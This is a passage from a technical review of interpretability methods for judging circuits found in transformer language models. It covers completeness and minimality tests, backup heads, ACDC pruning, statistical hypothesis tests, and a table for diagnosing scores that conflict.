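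**A divided address forms an AND gate** when the prompt contains a decoy for each part. In the earlier two-token example, the match scores 10, a decoy that shares only the previous token scores 6, and a decoy that shares only the older token scores 4. Removing either address head makes the match tie with one of the decoys, so the match outscores both only when both heads work. On a prompt without decoys, the same two heads act as an ADDER, because each adds a fixed amount to the match's score.

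**Margins that add form an ADDER**, which is why the remove-one and keep-one tests agreed on the margin in the four-head model.

The gate therefore depends on the score and the prompts as well as on the heads. A retrieval head and the address head it reads are a special case because they work in series. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that corrupting the parts of such a chain one at a time reveals all of them, while repairing them one at a time reveals only the last. The retrieval head's output from a working run already contains the answer, so restoring it recovers the answer even if the address is still missing.

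### Results of the combined search

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with three tasks: naming the recipient of an object, completing a range of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its noun. For each task, they built circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections with a greedy search, a gradient estimate and a learned mask. They compared circuits of equal size so that the combined search could not do better simply by including more connections.

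Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model noticeably more than removing one found by corruption alone, as measured by both accuracy and KL divergence. The improvement was largest for the gradient estimate, the method that should miss OR gates entirely. When run alone, circuits from the combined search did about as well as those from corruption and better than those from repair, except with the gradient estimate, where the combined search was clearly ahead of corruption.

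The combined search also gave more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues built 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair disagreed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the recipient task, pairs from the combined search disagreed on fewer connections on average than pairs from corruption alone, by about 127 for the greedy search, 510 for the learned mask and 15 for the gradient estimate. A search that keeps only one of several interchangeable inputs can keep a different one each time, so disagreement between repeated searches may mean that the circuit is incomplete.

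ADDERs contributed much more to the output than AND or OR gates, and OR gates usually connected parts in nearby layers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are hard to prove better in practice, since they are about as faithful as existing ones.

### What removing the whole circuit can miss

Chen and colleagues measured completeness only by removing the whole circuit, which can hide the kind of redundancy they were looking for. Suppose a two-layer model has one address head and two retrieval heads that both read its address. Either retrieval head alone is enough for the lookup, and the model guesses between two answers when the lookup fails. The proposed circuit contains the address head and retrieval head 1.

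| Removed from both | Circuit's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 100% |
| address head | 50% | 50% |
| retrieval head 1 | 50% | 100% |
| both | 50% | 50% |

Removing the whole circuit reduces the model to guessing, so the circuit passes the removal test even though it omits the second retrieval head. That head fails only because the removal also takes away the address it needs. Retrieval head 1 alone is the only one of the four subsets whose removal reveals the omission.

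Searching for another circuit after removing the first has the same weakness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed its circuits for recognising living things from four models and repeated the search on what remained. The new circuits recovered almost nothing. This is evidence against a compact, fully separate backup, but the paper notes that redundancy could still be spread over many connections. The search would also miss a backup that shares a necessary part with the original circuit.

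Removing a circuit can lower accuracy sharply even if the circuit isn't specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared six tasks in five models, using circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. With one method of finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many parts, mostly MLP blocks. Removal experiments should therefore also remove a circuit for an unrelated task as a control.

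### Adding backup heads to a known circuit

If the test shows that a circuit is incomplete, the next step is to add heads and test it again. Gong and colleagues did this for the recipient task in GPT-2 small. They started with a circuit that lacked the backup heads and added the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by how much their importance grows after damage.

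Their incompleteness score differs from the one Wang and colleagues used in two ways. It uses a single set K, the three primary heads, and it compares drops in the margin instead of the remaining margins:

incompleteness = |(F(M) − F(M∖K)) − (F(C) − F(C∖K))|

A score of 0 means the circuit and the model lose the same amount when the primary heads are removed. Adding the eight heads cut the score from 0.47 to 0.24.

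| Circuit | Incompleteness, in units of margin |
|---|---|
| Starting circuit | 0.474 |
| With eight random heads | 0.499 |
| With the next eight heads in the ranking | 0.342 |
| Previously documented circuit | 0.300 |
| With the eight highest-ranked heads | 0.236 |
| With the eight heads that matter most after the removal | 0.181 |

Adding the random heads did not help, so the improvement does not come simply from the circuit's larger size. The improvement also held across prompts, with a 95 percent interval of 0.21 to 0.27 for the reduction.

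The remaining half means the circuit and the model still respond differently to the loss of the primary heads, by about 9 percent of the intact margin. This doesn't mean half of the backup heads are missing, because much of the compensation described earlier came from outside the eight documented backups, and several small responses could make up the rest. The score also ignores direction, so by itself it cannot show whether the circuit loses too much or too little. It uses only one set K, so other removals could reveal larger differences, as the greedy search did for Wang and colleagues.

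The group with the lowest score need not contain the right heads, as the last row of the table shows. Gong and colleagues removed each group of eight together with the primary heads, then compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the documented backups and the primary heads. The average difference was 1.71 for the heads that mattered most after the removal and 0.99 for those chosen by conditional co-ablation. Adding the first group brought the circuit's overall response closer to the model's, but those heads were a worse match for the known backups.

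### When deleting a part improves completeness

Niels and Iván object that the original completeness score includes the case where K is empty, which is just the faithfulness error, so the worst incompleteness can never be smaller than that error. A circuit may then count as incomplete because it contains something harmful, even though "incomplete" normally means that something is missing.

Their example is the model described earlier, which has one working node, A, and two constants, +1 and −1, that cancel. The score is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when only one of the constants is present. Under zero ablation, the circuit {A, +1} scores 0 and the model scores 1, so the circuit is incomplete. Deleting +1 leaves {A}, which is complete because it scores 1 and also matches the model when A is removed from both.

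The score did detect a real mismatch. The circuit contained only one half of a cancelling pair, and adding −1 would have repaired it just as well as deleting +1. The incompleteness score measures disagreement but doesn't identify which change would fix it, so a researcher should try both additions and deletions.

The example also depends on zero ablation. Replacing a constant with its own mean changes nothing, so under mean ablation every circuit that contains A passes. If the constants vary slightly from prompt to prompt, the error from mean ablation should be similarly small.

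Gong and colleagues' formula removes the overlap with faithfulness by comparing drops, but it can score an incomplete circuit as complete. In the four-head model, removing head 1 lowers the circuit's margin from 4 to 0 and the model's from 8 to 4. The drops are equal, so the incompleteness is 0 even though the intact circuit has only half of the model's margin. Niels and Iván likewise warn that a relative version of the score can label clearly incomplete circuits as complete.

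It is therefore safest to report the faithfulness error first, then both scores, with their signs, for each damaging set K. The parts outside the circuit help on balance if the damaged model scores higher than the damaged circuit, and hurt on balance if it scores lower. Gao and Gao found heads that hurt, which they call "brakes". Removing these heads nearly tripled the intact model's margin, so a circuit that left them out could score higher than the full model.

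## Testing minimality and resolving conflicts between the scores

A circuit that contains every head is perfectly faithful and complete, so those two tests don't limit how many heads a researcher includes. Minimality does, but it has two versions that often give different results. A head is individually necessary if removing it alone noticeably changes the score. It is conditionally necessary if removing it noticeably changes the score after some set of other heads has been removed. Wang and colleagues used the conditional version in their definition, which every individually necessary head meets because the set of other heads can be empty.

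### The same head with and without its neighbours

In the four-head example, head 4 adds 1 to the margin regardless of what else the model contains, but its effect on the loss depends on how much margin the other heads add.

| Other heads already removed | Loss with head 4 | Loss without head 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| head 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | 0.0042 |
| head 1 | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
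| heads 1 and 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.186 |
| heads 1, 2 and 3 | 0.313 | 0.693 | 0.380 |

With a threshold of 0.05, head 4 fails the individual test and passes the conditional one. Its effect is more than 600 times larger in the last row than in the first. The conditional test can still reject weak heads, because a head that added only 0.1 to the margin would change the loss by at most 0.049, even if it were the only head left.

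Neither version finds the smallest circuit that works. All four heads are conditionally necessary, yet head 1 alone recovers 97.4 percent of the loss.

Sixteen runs cover every combination of kept and removed heads in a four-head circuit. In a larger circuit, the researcher has to choose which heads to remove first, and heads that seem to do the same job are the natural choice. The researcher then has to measure the chosen set again on new prompts, as with any selection of heads.

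### Pruning a two-layer model automatically

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for a small circuit. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output, testing each connection once. Let D(H) be the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and those of the partly pruned model H. ACDC deletes a connection for good if

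D(H without the connection) − D(H) < τ

where τ is a threshold chosen by the researcher. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. A connection that survives was necessary only when ACDC tested it, before it had tested many of the others, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. The procedure runs as follows on the four heads, with a threshold of 0.1 and the strongest head tested first.

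| Head tested | Divergence before | Divergence without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.016 | delete |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.125 | keep |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.047 | delete |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.125 | delete |

The resulting circuit is head 2 alone. If the procedure tests the weakest head first, it deletes heads 4, 3 and 2, which raises the divergence to only 0.016, and keeps head 1. The same rule and threshold produce two circuits with no head in common. The remaining head in each circuit is necessary, but neither circuit is complete.

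Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on Redwood's two-layer attention-only model, which has eight heads per layer. They used 40 web-text sequences of 300 tokens each and measured the divergence only where the model had to predict the second B in the pattern A B … A B. In one version, they replaced the values on deleted connections with values from a corrupted input, and in the other, with zeros. They count 305 connections in the model, 48 more than the 257 used earlier. The difference matches one internal link for each query, key and value of the 16 heads.

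At a threshold of 0.5623, both versions kept the previous-token head and the two induction heads that earlier work had identified by hand. Among circuits with more than 20 connections, ACDC's had a slightly lower loss for their size than those from two other methods. But the order of testing mattered on this task too, and ACDC did better when it tested the heads of a layer in increasing order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary labels.

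As a control, Conmy and colleagues shuffled the model's weights so that it could no longer do the lookup, then searched the shuffled model for a circuit that reproduced the trained model's predictions. All three methods did clearly worse than on the trained model. The two rival methods still had some success, especially when the replacement values were zeros, so they seem more prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

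ACDC also tends to miss negative heads, which work against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, it recovered them only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 connections, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed in their circuit.

### Hypothesis tests on the induction circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) ran five statistical tests on the zero-replacement version of ACDC's induction circuit. Their plot of the circuit shows only six connections, about 2 percent of the model's total. Two full textbook lookups would need nine: three inputs and one output for each retrieval head, and one input for the previous-token head that both retrieval heads share.

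| Criterion | Question | Result for the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Do the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often? | fails; the circuit wins on 3% of inputs |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, is the remaining model's score unrelated to the intact model's? | passes |
| Minimality | Does each connection matter more than a randomly added one? | passes |
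| Sufficiency | Is the circuit more faithful than random circuits? | passes, even against random circuits with 30% of the model's connections |
| Partial necessity | Does removing the circuit do more damage than removing a random one of the same size? | passes |

The circuit is therefore small and has no idle parts, but it doesn't reproduce the model. Equivalence is a strict criterion because it counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores the size of the difference. In the four-head example, heads 1, 2 and 3 recover 99.9 percent of the loss but score slightly below the full model on every prompt, so they would win on 0 percent of inputs.

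The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the new connections, and records how much the score changes. Shi and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times to estimate how much removing an irrelevant connection changes the score. A connection counts as unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect exceeds fewer than 90 percent of these reference effects.

This test checks whether each part is individually necessary, and it is very easy to pass. Head 4 in the four-head model would pass, because removing it causes a change of 0.0006, while removing an irrelevant head causes none. Two published GPT-2 small circuits failed the test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections from the circuit for naming the recipient of an object, and about half from the circuit for completing a range of years, with little effect on faithfulness.

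The independence result is weaker evidence than the minimality result. The independence test showed no significant relationship between the two scores, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test would miss a real one. The test also removes the whole circuit at once, so it can miss a substitute that shares a part with the circuit. None of the five tests removes the same subset of heads from both the circuit and the model, so the circuit's completeness in the strict sense remains untested.

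### More heads than the task requires

A head can be necessary in a trained model even though the task could be done without it. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained three 12-layer models with one head per layer on a three-step lookup. In an input of the form C D … B C … A B … A, the model starts from the final A, finds B, uses B to find C, and uses C to find D.

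All three models used four heads, although three are enough. In one of them, a single head could have done what the heads in layers 7 and 11 did. The heads outside the circuits did nothing useful. In every model, the first useful head connected the two tokens of each pair, as an address head does, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly.

Removing a head from the trained model would not produce the three-head solution, because the remaining heads would need different weights. A minimality test therefore shows which heads the trained model uses, but it does not show the smallest number of heads the task requires.

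Muşat also traced a circuit in a 24-layer model that had learned a four-step lookup. Several paths in it connected the same positions, and its mean squared error rose from 0.031 to 0.045 after ablation.

A two-layer model with one head per layer, like the one Bietti and colleagues trained, is the opposite extreme. If such a model relies on the textbook lookup, its address head and retrieval head are each necessary, and the two versions of minimality give the same result because there is no spare head.

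### When no single head is necessary

When Gao and Gao removed single heads from Qwen3-4B, the largest drop in performance was 0.14 nats, from removing a head that encodes the class of the final sentence. Removing a reader, or retrieval head, lowered performance by at most 0.09 nats. By comparison, changing the class of the final sentence moves the margin by 1.33 nats.

These small effects can be misleading, as results from Llama-3.2-3B show. Gao and Gao removed each of 288 heads alone, and 271 of these removals changed the margin by no more than 0.03 nats. They then removed together the 24 heads whose individual removal had raised the margin most, and the margin rose by 1.90 nats on new prompts. Removing 24 random heads raised it by only 0.12 nats.

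They explain the large number of heads with a limit on what each one can write. A head's direct contribution to the margin is at most

m · ‖W Δv‖ · ‖w‖ / ρ

where m is its attention to the relevant labels, Δv is the difference between the vectors it would copy for the two labels, and W is the matrix it applies to them. The vector w is the direction that separates the two answers, and ρ is the scale factor of the final normalisation. No head in Qwen3-4B contributed more than 0.2 nats directly. A head's contribution can therefore swing by at most 0.4, from +0.2 to −0.2, and a swing of 1.33 nats needs at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads supplied half of the swing and 46 supplied 80 percent.

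The limit applies only to what heads write directly to the logits, so an earlier head could still be indispensable if other heads amplify its signal. Two heads that encode the final sentence carried 40 percent of the swing through other heads. Ablating them one at a time worsened performance by 0.14 and 0.12 nats, so neither was indispensable, though the formula alone could not have shown this.

If limited output were the whole explanation, amplifying a few readers could compensate for removing the rest. Gao and Gao tested this by removing 17 of 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 nats on rare-word labels and 0.50 on symbols. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced these losses only to 0.46 and 0.44, and multiplying it by eight made them worse. The removed readers must therefore have supplied something the other three lacked, rather than simply duplicating them.

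Gao and Gao did not run the conditional test, so no head has failed Wang and colleagues' criterion. One of Gao and Gao's screens suggests that many heads would pass. Removing the unlisted heads in layers 22 and 23 at once lowered the margin on rare-word labels by 0.36 nats, although the effects of removing them separately summed to a decrease of only 0.01. Some of these heads raised the margin when removed alone, but not when the others had already been removed.

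### A larger circuit that beats the model

As Gao and Gao added heads to their circuit, its margin moved closer to the intact model's and then exceeded it. Their circuit of 79 heads fell short of the intact margin. A study of labels with ordinary meanings, such as "animal", led them to add 110 more heads, for a total of 189. The table gives margins in nats when the outputs of all other heads at the last position are replaced with those from matched prompts.

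| Heads kept | Symbol labels | Rare-word labels |
|---|---|---|
| all (intact model) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 189 heads outscored the model because the unlisted heads, on balance, suppressed the answer. Removing only the unlisted heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 nats on symbols and 0.99 on rare words. Removing only those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65.

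Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within these layers because removing the leftover heads there does not hurt performance. This shows that the circuit is not missing a large group of helpful heads, but Wang and colleagues define completeness differently. By their definition of faithfulness, the larger circuit is worse than the smaller one, because its margin differs from the intact model's by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the smaller circuit. A full explanation of the model's margin would have to include the leftover heads that lower it.

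### How the number of readers depends on their strength

Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer attention-only model by hand to check that the parts they had found could perform the task. The first layer writes each sentence's class into its label and marks repeated labels, the second pools these marks, and the third contains the readers, each with a capped output.

| Readers | Margin (nats) | Margin per reader |
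|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 0.13 |

With 20 readers, each supplies about 5 percent of the margin, so a 10 percent threshold would reject each one individually, although together they supply all of it. The model proves that capped readers can add up to a large margin, but because Gao and Gao built the cap in, it cannot show that a cap is why trained models use so many readers.

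They also trained four-layer models with eight heads per layer on a synthetic version of the task. These models reached margins of around 10 nats with only one or two readers in the last layer, so a single head can write a strong answer in a small model. In the labelling model of Singh and colleagues, which is also small, all eight second-layer heads retrieve, although one is enough. A model may need many heads because each head's output is limited, but models sometimes use more heads than they need, and Gao and Gao leave open why training spreads retrieval across heads.

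### One circuit with backups, or several circuits

Two 2026 papers that share an author disagree about what it means when different searches find different working circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a model can contain several distinct mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, so the different circuits are not explained by backup heads that activate only after damage. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) argues that circuits that look different can perform the same computation.

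Chen, Jin and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for circuits that correctly predict the recipient of an object when every connection outside the circuit is set to zero. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were 100 percent accurate. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both.

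This overlap is about twice what chance would produce, although the paper calls it close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. The circuits from 20 such searches differed in most of their connections, but 11 connections appeared in every circuit, and those 11 alone were more than 90 percent accurate. By chance, no connection would appear in all 20.

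The removal results are also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46 percent, about the same as guessing between two names. If the two circuits worked in parallel, as in Wang and colleagues' thought experiment, the second should have kept the model working. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or other parts of the model interfere with what remains. Restoring only the shared connections would help decide between these explanations.

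Running a circuit alone also cannot show that it is active in the intact model. The test removes everything else, including any primary heads, so a circuit made of backup heads could pass. To tell coexisting circuits from backups, a researcher has to measure what each contributes before removing anything.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also reduced the shared core to three connections that were 86.7 percent accurate alone. They run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 percent. The three form a single chain, so removing one connection breaks it. The drop after a second removal must therefore involve other routes through the same parts.

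This tiny circuit probably answers correctly by counting names rather than by performing a lookup. Head 10.7 is a negative head, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The circuit gives it no query or key input, so it should spread its attention evenly. Each prompt contains the wrong name twice and the right name once, so even attention lowers the wrong name's logit more. A test that only compares the two names cannot distinguish this from a lookup.

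Repeated searches find more similar circuits when the score is stricter. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran another search method several times on the same task with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6 percent of their connections when the objective only required circuits to favor the right answer, and 34 percent when it required them to match the model's whole output distribution.

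*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* is more directly relevant to retrieval because it studies copying. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word and ten distractors, then repeats the five random words. The model has to predict the target. The paper compares words that were rare in the training data with words that were common. In five Pythia models, ACDC found different circuits for different frequency bands, and even for repeated samples from the same band.

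Connections found in only one band also helped with words from the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between runs on rare and common words also showed that the values were interchangeable. As a check, the paper applied the same procedure to small models trained to follow two different rules and did detect separate mechanisms.

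The evidence for a single mechanism is therefore stronger for copying, where the paper compared the computations as well as the lists of connections. However, its searches varied word frequency without trying to make the circuits differ. Penalizing overlap might have led to more distinct alternatives. According to both papers, finding one working circuit does not show that it is the only one.

The architecture of a two-layer attention-only model resolves part of the conflict, because retrieval heads cannot respond to one another's removal. Any heads that can replace one another are therefore already active in the intact model.

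*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also shows that scores can conflict when tests keep different units of a circuit. Keeping every output of a selected part, instead of only the listed connections, raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers should therefore check that two studies kept the same units before comparing their scores.

### Which test to run when the scores conflict

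When two scores disagree, the replacement values are the first thing to check, because a bad choice can distort every other result. If the conflict remains, its pattern usually suggests a cause and a test that can confirm it.

| Pattern of scores | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit does no better than random heads | replacement values far from normal outputs, or the wrong heads | repeat with values from matched prompts |
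| The circuit recovers nearly all of the loss but much less of the margin | the loss saturates and hides missing heads | search again by margin, keeping one head at a time |
| Every connection matters, but the circuit scores below the model on almost every input | the circuit is too small | restore omitted connections one at a time |
| The circuit matches the model until both lose the same heads | substitutes outside the circuit | keep each omitted head alone, then measure its effect after the damage |
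| The circuit scores above the model | omitted heads that oppose the answer, or substitute prompts that reveal it | inspect the substitutes, then remove the omitted heads by layer |
| A head costs little when removed but works well alone | redundant heads | remove it together with its likely duplicates and compare margins |
| A head costs little when removed and works badly alone, but its group is essential | a divided address, or many weak heads | use decoys and output swaps, with random groups from the same layer as a control |
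| A head is essential but does nothing alone | it works in series with another head | keep the two together |
| A first-layer head matters only when attention can change | it guides where later heads look | remove its output from the keys and queries separately |
| A head matters more after another is removed | takeover, normalisation or a saturated score | fix the normalisation, then freeze the head at its intact output |
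| Repeated searches find different circuits that all work | interchangeable parts, or a score that is too easy to satisfy | match the whole output distribution, then swap internal values between inputs |
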